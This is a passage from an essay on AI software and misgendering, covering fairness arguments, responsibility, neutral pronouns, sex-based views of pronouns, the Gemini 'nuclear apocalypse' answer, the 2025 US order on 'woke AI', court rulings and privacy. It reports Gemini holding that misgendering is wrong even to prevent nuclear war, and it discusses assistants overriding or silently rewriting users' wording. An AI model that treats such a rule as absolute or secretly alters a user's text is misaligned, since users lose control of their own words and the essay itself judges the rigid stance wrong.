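People sometimes put the first premise more strongly by claiming that most of the errors fall on trans and nonbinary people, which can easily be false. Suppose a product misgenders 20 per cent of trans and nonbinary people and 1 per cent of everybody else. Among 10,000 people, of whom 100 are trans or nonbinary, it misgenders 20 trans and nonbinary people and 99 cisgender people, such as women with names more common among men. The unfairness is that the risk for a trans or nonbinary person is 20 times as high.

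Products differ in whether they have such a gap. The 2023 models had a very large one, but by 2025 the best models filled in single blanks as accurately with neopronouns as with *he*, so the 2023 figures can't support the premise for those models. The premise has stronger support where software infers the wrong pronoun from a person's name or voice.

Correcting an error is also harder for some people than for others. Dembroff and Wodak describe Asher, a new graduate student whom most people take for a woman. His adviser calls him *she* in front of other staff. Asher can correct her and reveal that he is trans, or keep quiet and let a falsehood about him stand. A cisgender man whom a summary calls *she* can complain without disclosing anything, and his colleagues will probably laugh about it with him.

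Computing researchers usually discuss this kind of unfairness as representational harm, which concerns portrayal and recognition. They distinguish it from allocational harm, the unfair distribution of things such as loans and jobs. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds a third idea, capability fairness, which requires a model to perform equally well for different groups unless the difference is justified. The fairness argument is mainly about capability. Researchers can measure differences in performance without asking whether anyone suffered, but they still have to decide what would justify a difference.

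*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists stereotyping, under-representation, denigration and failures of recognition as forms of representational harm. Researchers have concentrated on stereotyping. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett and colleagues (2020) sorted studies of bias in language software by the techniques they used, and put more than 50 under stereotyping and four under allocational harm. Misgendering is mostly a failure of recognition. It may accompany a stereotype, as when software assumes that a doctor is a man, but a summary that calls Alex *he* would misgender them even if no stereotype were involved.

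Calling misgendering a representational harm classifies it without showing that it is wrong. The term is also slightly misleading, because it can apply even when a psychologist could not detect that anyone is worse off. Using it to imply damage to mental health requires the same evidence as the harm argument. If the objection is that the software treats a group as if it did not exist, the point is about respect or fairness, and "wrong" would be a clearer word than "harm".

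One objection to the fairness argument is that rare words are hard for models to learn, so poorer results for neopronouns are nobody's fault. This was more persuasive in 2023, before strong models proved able to learn them. Another objection is that the argument applies equally to many other groups. Software also serves speakers of small languages and people with unusual accents worse than others, and a developer can't put everyone first. That is true, so fairness gives pronoun errors some priority but doesn't put them first. But fairness does rule out ranking faults purely by the number of customers affected, since a small group would then always come last.

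### When nobody meant any harm

Good intentions affect how much blame people deserve, but people can do wrong without meaning to. A cook who forgets that a sauce contains peanuts doesn't mean to hurt an allergic customer, but he has still failed her because he could have checked, and he owes her more than an explanation of his motives. Kapusta similarly argues that a trans person may challenge how others use gendered words, whatever those speakers' knowledge or skill with language. In *Constructing and Being Constructed*, a dissertation on microaggressions against trans people, Sumpter (2020) also treats responsibility as a question that arises in everyday interactions where people disagree about what someone's action meant.

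Not knowing about a problem is a better excuse than meaning well, but only until the problem is public. A small company might not have foreseen in 2017 that a writing tool would suggest the wrong pronoun. Reuters reported in November 2018 that Google had run into this problem, and researchers have published tests of language models since then. A company whose own forum contains complaints about misgendering can't claim that it didn't expect more.

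Philosophers writing about misgendering mostly have human speakers in mind, although Dembroff and Wodak note that their reasoning also has implications for institutions. One reasonable way to extend it to software is to ask who could have foreseen or prevented a particular error. The firm that trained the model influences how well it keeps to a stated pronoun. The company that built the summariser decides whether the model ever receives Alex's saved pronoun, *they*. Alex's employer chose the product, could have asked about pronouns before buying it and can turn the summaries off. The person who ran the meeting may be able to read the summary before it goes out.

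Several of them can be responsible for the same mistaken *he*, and a failure by one doesn't excuse the others. The employer can't retrain the model, but it can tell staff how to report errors and make sure somebody corrects them. If the summariser's makers know that hosts rarely check the summaries, they can't defend themselves by saying that a host should have.

A doctor who signs a clinical note adopts its words, so a pronoun that an AI scribe guessed wrong becomes the doctor's own statement about the patient. The doctor is then responsible for the error, but so is the scribe's developer, who could have designed the software to take the pronoun from the patient's record or to leave it out.

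### Guesses, overridden pronouns and users' instructions

The three arguments apply most clearly when software overrides a pronoun that someone has stated. The person has used their authority over the matter, and the software's makers could have respected it, often with little effort. Someone who rejects one of the arguments may still accept the conclusion because of another.

A wrong guess is different because the person has not said anything that the software could contradict. It may still upset them, and the risk is unfair if it falls much more heavily on some people than on others. On Bettcher's view, the fault lies in deciding for the person without asking. But asking is not always appropriate. Dembroff and Wodak imagine a lecturer taking a question from an unfamiliar student at the back of the hall, whose gender is not obvious from their appearance. Asking about it in public would be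 grossly inappropriate, but the lecturer can say "the student at the back". Software can similarly use names or *they* until it has better information, so the duty is to avoid unnecessary guesses rather than to guess correctly.

When a user tells a chatbot to call Maria *he*, the user chooses the word. If the text is an email to her colleagues, the user wrongs her much as Latham wronged McGregor, and the developer has helped. If it is a private note, Dembroff and Wodak would still object, because the words people use in private shape how they speak in public. But they accept that it would have been much better if Latham had muttered the word under his breath.

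A novelist who asks for a hostile character's dialogue is not calling any real person *he*, so none of the three arguments counts against the request. The same is true of a historian who quotes a letter or a teacher who writes an example of misgendering for a lesson. The arguments therefore support more care when the text is about a real person and is likely to reach that person or others who know them, but they don't support a rule that software must never produce a wrong pronoun.

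### Using *they* for everyone

Dembroff and Wodak also reach a conclusion they call radical, that English speakers should stop using *he* and *she* and use one neutral pronoun for everybody, either *they* or a new word such as *ze*. Software that followed this policy would never guess pronouns or need to store them, and could not reveal anyone's gender through them.

The first of their three reasons is that the alternatives are worse. Keeping *he* and *she* while giving all nonbinary people a single third pronoun puts very different people into one leftover category, much as some countries once reserved marriage for straight couples and offered gay couples civil unions. A separate pronoun for every gender would be more equal but unmanageable, since New York City alone recognises 31 gender identities and adults find it very hard to learn even one new pronoun.

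This reason is weaker for software. A program can store 31 sets of pronouns as easily as three. Human readers would still have to understand the result, but it is easier to recognise *xyr* in a sentence than to produce it while speaking.

The second reason is privacy. Asher's dilemma arises only because his adviser has to choose a pronoun that marks gender. Similarly, a man who mentions his partner may be asked "Is she looking forward to the trip?" and must then either reveal that he is gay or mislead a colleague. The third reason is that using *he* and *she* implies that a person's gender is always relevant, even to whether they won a literary prize. Dembroff and Wodak compare this with an imaginary English that had one pronoun for thin people and another for fat people, which most readers would find objectionable. They also cite studies linking gendered language with rigid beliefs about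 gender, but concede that this evidence is inconclusive, since Turkish has no gendered pronouns and sexism is still common in Turkey.

The proposal is a problem for people who have said that their pronoun is *she* or *he*. The writer Julia Serano, a trans woman who uses *she*, objects to people using neutral pronouns for her without her consent, and has noticed that they seem to do so only for trans people. While most women are called *she*, calling a trans woman *they* can imply that she is not really a woman. Dembroff and Wodak accept this, and advise speakers to begin with themselves and with people whose gender nobody doubts, not with trans men and women. With Saguy and Williams, who support a similar proposal, they later wrote *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*, where "Eventually" reflects the same caution.

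They think that institutions can move faster. If a journal uses *they* for everyone, its readers have no reason to see its use for a trans woman as pointed. A company might make the same defence of a summariser that always writes *they*. But if somebody pastes "Maria said they would call the supplier" into an email, recipients who have never heard of the policy may wonder why Maria is *they* when the other women in the thread are *she*. The defence also fails if the software uses *they* unevenly, as happened in the rewrites that Kotek and colleagues collected.

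The company might answer that Maria has no right to a particular pronoun. Gheaus's position supports this, since Gheaus thinks nobody has a claim to be treated as a given gender. Gheaus also thinks that treating anybody according to a gender role wrongs them, and that misgendering wrongs them further because they particularly reject the role. Dembroff and Wodak also deny that the duty not to misgender rests on people's preferences. In their view, Maria probably wants *she* because English uses it for all other women, and she would have no reason to mind *they* if everyone else were called *they* too.

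That may be true of a future English, but no software company can bring it about by changing its own product. Until then, a summariser can avoid both guessing pronouns and slighting Maria by using *they* for people who have stated no pronoun and the stated pronoun for everyone else. If the company does not want to store anyone's pronouns, it can repeat her name, which denies nothing about her.

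## Where the duty is disputed: belief, neutrality, privacy and law

A policy of using people's stated pronouns assumes that their word settles which pronouns are right. Some people disagree because they think *he* and *she* indicate a person's sex. Others don't mind which pronoun someone prefers but object to any rule that makes them use it. California's highest court has upheld a law against misgendering in care homes, while a presidential order cites a chatbot's refusal to misgender someone as an example of ideological bias.

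### Pronouns as reports of sex

In *Pronoun Problems* (2023), the philosopher Alex Byrne defends the view that *he* and *she* convey sex. "She is in the field" is correct when said of a mare, and a speaker who learns that the animal is a stallion will switch to *he*. English uses the same pronouns for humans, so Byrne thinks they convey the same information about people.

Denying a sentence does not remove what its pronoun implies. Someone who says "It is false that she is in the field" still implies that the animal is female. Likewise, "Dr Ampleforth isn't at the door" still implies that Ampleforth is a doctor. Linguists call this a conventional implicature, something a word conveys by its meaning that isn't the point of the sentence.

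On this account, calling Maria *she* conveys something false, however kind the intention. Byrne calls *she* Maria's "courtesy" pronoun and *he* her "linguistically correct" one, but he doesn't conclude that people should always use the linguistically correct pronoun. His main example is Tom, a trans man with a beard whose colleagues mostly don't know that he is trans. Byrne thinks that calling Tom *she* at work would be cruel and would invade his privacy.

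Byrne asks whether misgendering is ever permissible. Suppose two close friends are privately discussing whether Tom could become pregnant while taking testosterone, and they refer to Tom as *she*. Dembroff and Wodak would object that this disrespects Tom, implies that others may exclude him from places meant for men, and makes his conduct harder to understand. Byrne answers that the friends are not humiliating Tom, revealing a secret or, in his view, saying anything false. He adds that sex does not settle who may go where, since a father can take his small daughter into the men's toilets. He also argues that people can understand conduct without the custom behind it applying to the person, since a tourist's bow to his hosts makes sense even if the custom doesn't apply to foreigners.

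Byrne is more doubtful about *they* for nonbinary people. Angel Haze, a rapper Dembroff and Wodak use as an example, said in a 2016 interview that *him* or *her* didn't matter and that *they* sounded like four people. Some nonbinary people use *she* or *he*, so "He is nonbinary" is not a contradiction. Byrne also fears that if people who don't fit gender stereotypes become *they*, English speakers will associate *she* and "woman" more closely with conventional femininity.

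The philosopher Kathleen Stock takes a similar view in *Material Girls* (2021), a defence of the importance of biological sex. Byrne cites her for the idea that using courtesy pronouns is a kind of pretence. Stock uses them by default, but not for trans women who attack women, such as Karen White, who sexually assaulted inmates of an English women's prison. A speaker can have good reasons to withhold a courtesy, but if the pronoun is owed to the person, as Bettcher's principle implies, bad behaviour doesn't remove the obligation, just as people still call a convicted man *he*.

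### Replies to the sex-based view

Byrne's examples from animals show what *she* conveys when sex is all that a speaker knows or cares about. People also know each other by how they live, and some of Byrne's own evidence suggests that pronouns have long reflected this. He notes that doctors who treated trans patients in the 1960s and 1970s used pronouns that matched how those patients lived. When a British newspaper exposed the model April Ashley as trans in 1961, its headline put "her" in scare quotes, but the article still used feminine pronouns.

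Byrne regards this as courtesy. He points out that people who oppose trans women's participation in women's sport often call an athlete *he*, and that their opponents don't usually accuse them of bad English. Both *he* and *she* are common for trans women among competent speakers, so English may currently have two uses of *she*. The philosopher Matt Lutz, debating Byrne on Spencer Case's podcast episode *Gender, Pronouns and Linguistic Negotiation*, similarly thinks "woman" has a traditional meaning and a trans-inclusive one, and that people can accept both as legitimate. If the same is true of *she*, a colleague who uses it for Maria says nothing false.

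An accurate statement can still wrong someone, as when a doctor reads out a patient's diagnosis in the waiting room. Byrne accepts this in Tom's case, which considerably narrows the dispute about software. Meeting summaries, references and medical notes circulate among colleagues and officials, so they are much more like remarks at Tom's workplace than a private talk between friends. By Byrne's standard, it would be wrong for a summary to reveal Tom's sex by calling him *she*.

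The disagreement about Alex is wider. Byrne thinks that if a pronoun would upset a nonbinary person, that is a reason not to use it in their presence, but he sees an initial case for resisting *they* altogether. Judith Butler, the philosopher of gender, holds that people give and receive recognition partly by referring to others as they ask. Amia Srinivasan recalls in the London Review of Books that Butler made this point in a draft reply to her, a few lines after mistakenly calling Srinivasan *he*. On Butler's view, using a pronoun is a way of treating someone as well as describing them, so whether it matches their sex can't settle whether to use it.

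### Whose conscience is at stake

Byrne also objects to laws that require people to use certain pronouns. Suppose somebody accepts that Ampleforth is at the door but doesn't believe that Ampleforth is a doctor. Byrne thinks the law shouldn't force them to say "Ampleforth, a doctor, is at the door", whatever Ampleforth's feelings. He asks why it should be different for someone who believes that *she* means "female" and is legally required to call Maria *she*.

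His example also suggests a compromise, which is to use the name, as in "Ampleforth is at the door." Likewise, someone who thinks *she* is false of Maria can use her name. This conveys nothing about her sex and meets the duty that Dembroff and Wodak defend, which is only to avoid the wrong pronoun. It works less well if the speaker uses pronouns for everyone except Maria, since she and others will notice.

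Freedom of conscience protects people from having to profess what they don't believe. A summariser has no beliefs, so a rule about its pronouns can burden only people, such as its engineers and owners. An engineer who passes Alex's saved *they* to the model is not professing anything about gender, just as a postman doesn't endorse the letters he delivers. The company's owners may have a claim if the product exists to express their views, as when a church builds a chatbot to explain its teaching. The owners of a firm that sells meeting summaries to thousands of employers aren't using the product to speak in this way, and customers would be surprised to learn that the summaries expressed the owners' beliefs about sex.

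The user often has the strongest claim of conscience. Suppose Marcus writes "Alex said he would call" and an email assistant changes *he* to *they* and sends the message without showing him. The message now contains a word he may reject, sent under his name. A nurse who regards Maria as a woman could object just as fairly if a scribe wrote *he* in a note that the nurse had to sign. Letting people review and change a text before it goes out protects both. So conscience gives most software companies little reason to ignore stated pronouns, but it gives them a good reason not to change a user's words secretly.

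### Gemini and the nuclear apocalypse

In February 2024, an X user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether it would be right to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent trans woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini answered that it would not, according to *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (The Week, 2024). A longer quotation in *Google AI* (The New American) shows that Gemini then called the question "a complex one".

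Google was already facing criticism over Gemini's pictures, which had changed the race of historical figures. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the chatbot's bias "totally unacceptable" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*). Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, called Gemini's answer about Jenner extremely alarming. The Daily Dot then reported that Grok answered the question in the same way.

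The answer treats the duty not to misgender as absolute, meaning that nothing can outweigh it. Philosophers contrast this with a *pro tanto* duty, which has real weight but can be outweighed. For example, if you promised to meet a friend for lunch, it is wrong to miss it because something better came up, but not because you stopped to help at an accident.

The arguments for correct pronouns support only a duty that can be outweighed. A nuclear war would harm trans people far more than a wrong pronoun would, and letting Jenner die to avoid calling her *he* would not respect her. Even Byrne, who criticises Dembroff and Wodak, thinks they would let the duty give way to save someone from being shot. Gemini's answer was wrong by the standards of people who take misgendering seriously, so it is poor evidence of what they believe.

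The model may have learned to avoid misgendering from examples in which avoiding it had no downside. Grok's similar answer would fit this explanation, because Musk had promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. But this is a guess, and chatbots can give different answers to the same question.

More ordinary cases show better where the duty gives way. A 16-year-old who goes by *he* at school may ask a chatbot for a letter to his grandparents that calls him *she*, because they don't know he is trans and he is afraid of their reaction. A notice about a missing trans woman may have to include her former name if it is the one on the passport she is carrying. In such cases, a program that never used a rejected pronoun or name would endanger the people it was supposed to protect. But the duty easily outweighs a slightly clumsier sentence or a few days of an engineer's time.

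### The American order on "woke AI"

Seventeen months later, the Gemini answer reappeared in President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which gives three examples of models that it says sacrificed accuracy to ideology. Two concern images, one involving race and the other race and sex. In the third, a model had advised a user not to "misgender" someone "even if necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse". The order names no company, but Gizmodo linked the example to Gemini and noted that Trump's supporters had made the question a litmus test for chatbots.

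The order lists "transgenderism" among the ideas it objects to in AI models, so its hostility to the beliefs behind the duty is plain. Its requirements are narrower. They cover only language models that federal agencies buy, and the text advises the government to be hesitant about regulating models in the private market. Agencies must choose models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models give truthful answers to factual questions, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty.
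- **Ideological neutrality:** models don't manipulate answers in favour of dogmas, and developers don't deliberately build in ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

A developer can meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on 11 December 2025. The guidance doesn't mention misgendering or pronouns. It repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the phrase "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), which follows "ideological dogmas" in the order. Agencies must ask vendors for their acceptable-use rules, a technical summary of the model, user guides and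 a way to report outputs that break the principles. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

Neither document bans the use of stated pronouns. If a civil servant tells a model that Maria uses *she* and asks for a summary, the user has prompted the pronoun, which the neutrality principle allows. A model that refuses to write *he* for Maria even when the civil servant asks is harder to defend under that principle, because the judgment is then the developer's, though disclosing it may be enough to comply. An official who agreed with Byrne could also argue that *she* is untrue of Maria and so breaks the first principle, which does not specify which view of pronouns is correct.

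Agencies may also ask vendors about changes the vendors made to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one. Read literally, that includes cities and states. Byrne quotes New York City's guidance on its human rights law, which requires employers to use the pronouns people state. A vendor that had set its product to follow stated pronouns for customers in New York might therefore have to disclose that to a federal agency.

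The guidance's practical effect is uncertain. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and largely spares existing contracts, which most of the big developers already had. Hickok also complains that agencies kept using Grok despite evidence that it was neither objective nor neutral. But a vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. Some vendors may therefore avoid anything that looks like a position on gender.

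### What neutrality could mean for a pronoun

GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy organisation, published *Build for Everyone*, its guidance for AI companies, in June 2026. Its president, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes there that "Neutrality is no longer an option." GLAAD's main case concerns medical evidence, so it is not simply the reverse of the executive order. Meta had announced that its Llama 4 models would present both sides of contentious issues. When GLAAD asked about "unwanted same-sex attraction", the model suggested conversion therapy, which aims to change a person's sexual orientation. According to GLAAD, every major American medical and mental health organisation has condemned the practice. Treating two sides as equal is a mistake when nearly all the evidence supports one of them.

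Medical evidence can't settle what the word *she* means. When a user asks about that dispute, a chatbot can explain Byrne's view and the replies to it and leave the user to judge. It can't do the same when it writes about Maria, because it has to refer to her somehow, and only repeating her name comes close to neutral wording.

GLAAD doesn't set a rule about which pronouns a model should use, and the conservative criticism of its guidance didn't concern pronouns either. The Daily Caller News Foundation, in *Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI*, accused GLAAD of wanting companies to censor speech that GLAAD considers homophobic. The article also questioned some of the evidence, noting that one violent remark by a companion chatbot came from anonymous Reddit posts that left out what the users had typed, and that some of the most offensive text came from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Both are fair points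 about the evidence.

Newer evidence is more favourable to the models. For QueerAF's *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create* (2026), researchers rated 504 answers about trans people from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judged four in five fully accurate. But 94 per cent explained trans people in legal or medical terms, so an answer can be accurate and still give a one-sided picture. The article also points out that other people can't see a private chat, so they can't challenge what it contains.

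Companies' general instructions to their models don't reliably predict how the models will use pronouns. In July 2025, after Grok had produced Nazi-themed posts, Michigan Public (2025) reported that xAI had told the model it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The company blamed outdated code and said it had fixed the problem. Neither that wording nor Meta's promise to present both sides mentions pronouns. A model following xAI's wording might call Maria *he* to make a point, and one following Meta's promise might add a paragraph about the gender debate to her reference letter. A company would do better to state separately how its model refers to real people and how it discusses the dispute.

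### Court rulings about human speakers

In 2017 California passed a law to protect LGBT residents of long-term care homes. One provision forbids staff to "willfully and repeatedly" use the wrong name or pronouns for a resident after being clearly told the right ones, as Ettinger (2025) explains in *Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of anti-misgendering statute*. The group Taking Offense sued, arguing that the provision criminalised and compelled speech, according to CalMatters. A state appeals court agreed that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

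The California Supreme Court reversed that decision on 6 November 2025 in *Taking Offense v. State of California* (2025). Four justices joined Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero's opinion, two others signed a separate concurrence and none dissented. The court held that the provision regulates discriminatory conduct and affects speech only incidentally. According to Bloomberg Tax's *California Ban on Misgendering Trans Elder Care Residents Upheld* (2025), the court stressed that residents are a "captive audience" and that staff may still express their views on gender to anyone, including residents. The possibility of criminal penalties did not change the result, according to Courthouse News' *California Supreme Court upholds misgendering law* (2025).

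Other courts have sided with speakers. In *Meriwether v. Hartop* (2021), a federal appeals court let a philosophy professor in Ohio sue his public university, which had disciplined him for refusing on religious grounds to call a trans student *she*. He had offered to use her surname instead. The two rulings are compatible because a university lecturer has a special freedom to speak on disputed questions, whereas a care worker serves someone who lives in the building and can't easily leave.

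Neither ruling was about software, and the Californian one applies to it only indirectly. The provision covers only staff who act willfully, so a program's wrong guess wouldn't violate it. But suppose Maria moves into a care home where software drafts the daily notes. She tells a nurse that the notes refer to her as *he*, and the nurse keeps signing them unchanged for months. Maria's lawyer could argue that the nurse was willfully and repeatedly failing to use her pronouns. That would be harder to argue if the nurse had reported the error and couldn't correct it.

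The reasoning about captive audiences also suggests that rules for software would be easiest to defend where people can't easily avoid it. A hospital patient can't avoid the hospital's notes, and an employee can't easily avoid the employer's meeting summaries, but someone using a chatbot at home can close it. A law that dictated how every chatbot must discuss gender would also look much more like control of opinion than a rule about how care homes treat residents would.

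A company might reply that its model's words are its own protected speech. American courts have not settled whether they are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. If courts do treat such output as speech, companies will have a stronger defence against rules that require or forbid particular pronouns.

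An English case shows why software shouldn't correct every pronoun. Byrne describes the trial of Tara Wolf, a trans woman who was convicted in 2018 of assaulting Maria MacLachlan. The judge told MacLachlan to call Wolf *she* or "the defendant" while giving evidence. She kept reverting to *he*, and the judge reportedly gave her "bad grace" as one reason for refusing her compensation. In December 2021, new guidance for judges accepted that a victim of domestic abuse or sexual violence may use the pronouns that fit their experience of the events, since having to change them could interfere with their evidence. A transcription program that changed a witness's *he* to *she* would falsify the record of the testimony.

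### Storing a pronoun without exposing its owner

Software with a person's pronouns on record is less likely to misgender them, but a company that stores pronouns also holds a partial list of its trans and nonbinary customers. GLAAD recommends that companies collect and keep as little information about gender identity as possible, use it only when people have opted in, and let them see and delete it. It warns that advertisers, thieves and governments may gain access to such data.

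The risk depends on who fills in the field. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 10 of whom are trans, and eight of those 10 enter a pronoun. If 10 per cent of the other 990 do so, trans people account for eight of the 107 entries, or about 7.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of all staff. If 60 per cent of the others do so, trans people account for eight of 602 entries, or 1.3 per cent. Widespread use therefore hides people like Maria, whose entry, *she*, is the same as most women's.

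It doesn't hide Alex, because few cisgender people enter *they*, and hardly any enter *xe*. It also doesn't help Maria if the system keeps a record that her entry changed from *he* to *she*. A company can reduce the danger by storing only the current pronoun, with no former name, recorded sex or log of changes. It can also make the field optional, since a compulsory one would force people who haven't come out to either reveal themselves or enter a pronoun they don't want.

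Guessing someone's gender also raises a privacy problem. GLAAD notes that models can infer a person's gender identity from their behaviour. If a program tried to avoid misgendering Alex by inferring that they were probably nonbinary, it would create a sensitive record without Alex's consent.

European data protection law limits the collection of gender data but also requires that data to be accurate. In *Mousse* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a French railway company didn't need to make customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them a ticket, because it could address them politely without a title. In *Deldits* (2025), the same court held that the authorities had to correct a trans man's gender in a public register and couldn't demand proof of surgery first. Together, the rulings suggest that a service should ask for gendered information only when necessary and correct it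 when the person says it is wrong.

Even if a database stores pronouns securely, the text that uses them may reach the wrong readers. Alex may use *they* with colleagues but not want a client in another country to know. If a summary that uses pronouns for Alex goes to both groups, it will either misgender Alex in front of the colleagues or out Alex to the client. Outing can't be undone, whereas a wrong pronoun can be corrected later. That is a good reason to use only Alex's name in the version for outsiders, unless Alex has chosen otherwise.

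Using names instead of pronouns doesn't guarantee privacy either. Byrne makes a similar point about neutral pronouns. A gay man whose partner is referred to as *they* may still reveal that he is gay when someone invites the couple to a dance. Similarly, a summary without pronouns can expose Alex by mentioning a support group or an old name. Software that removes pronouns but copies everything else from the transcript offers much less protection than it seems to.

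### When a user asks for a pronoun that someone rejects

A manager might ask a writing assistant for an email announcing Maria's promotion to the team and tell it to call her *he*. Maria will probably read the email, and so will people who work with her every day. Byrne's judgment about Tom applies here, especially if some of them don't know she is trans, so people on both sides of the philosophical dispute can object to the request. The assistant can use her name throughout instead of a pronoun and tell the manager it has done so. The manager can still change the wording to *he* personally.

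The case for complying is much stronger when users describe their own lives. Byrne mentions the writer Christine Benvenuto, whose husband of more than 20 years came out as a trans woman called Tracey. In her memoir, Benvenuto kept using *he* because she couldn't think or write about Tracey in any other way. The memoir is Benvenuto's account of her own marriage, and an assistant that insisted on *she* would change what Benvenuto was saying, though Tracey may reasonably feel wronged by the published book. The assistant could reasonably mention once that Tracey uses *she*, and then follow Benvenuto's wording. It should also follow the wording of a victim drafting a statement about an assault, probably without the reminder.

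Requests for private advice are different again because sex may matter to the answer. If Tom's friends ask a chatbot whether he could become pregnant while taking testosterone, the answer depends on whether he has a womb. The chatbot doesn't need to call him *she*, since "a trans man who still has a womb" is more precise than any pronoun. Byrne himself says it would probably feel more natural for the friends to keep saying *he* and state Tom's sex separately. If they use *she* anyway, the chatbot can answer the medical question without copying the pronoun or lecturing them about it.

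Sending Maria's account 50 posts that call her *he* is harassment. An assistant should refuse to write them for the same reason it would refuse to write 50 posts mocking her weight, and a developer can defend that refusal without taking a position on what pronouns mean.

Requests from parents are the hardest case. Suppose a father asks a writing assistant for a letter to his eight-year-old's school that uses *he*, and mentions that the child wants to be called *she*. Byrne worries that courtesy pronouns can mislead a young child about their sex, and the research on social transition is too weak to show whether using them helps or harms in the long run. The child has a view too, and the letter may influence which pronoun the teachers use. The assistant has only what the father has typed and can't interview the child, so it has little basis for overruling him. It can draft the letter in his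 words and, if he asks for advice, tell him that the evidence is uncertain.
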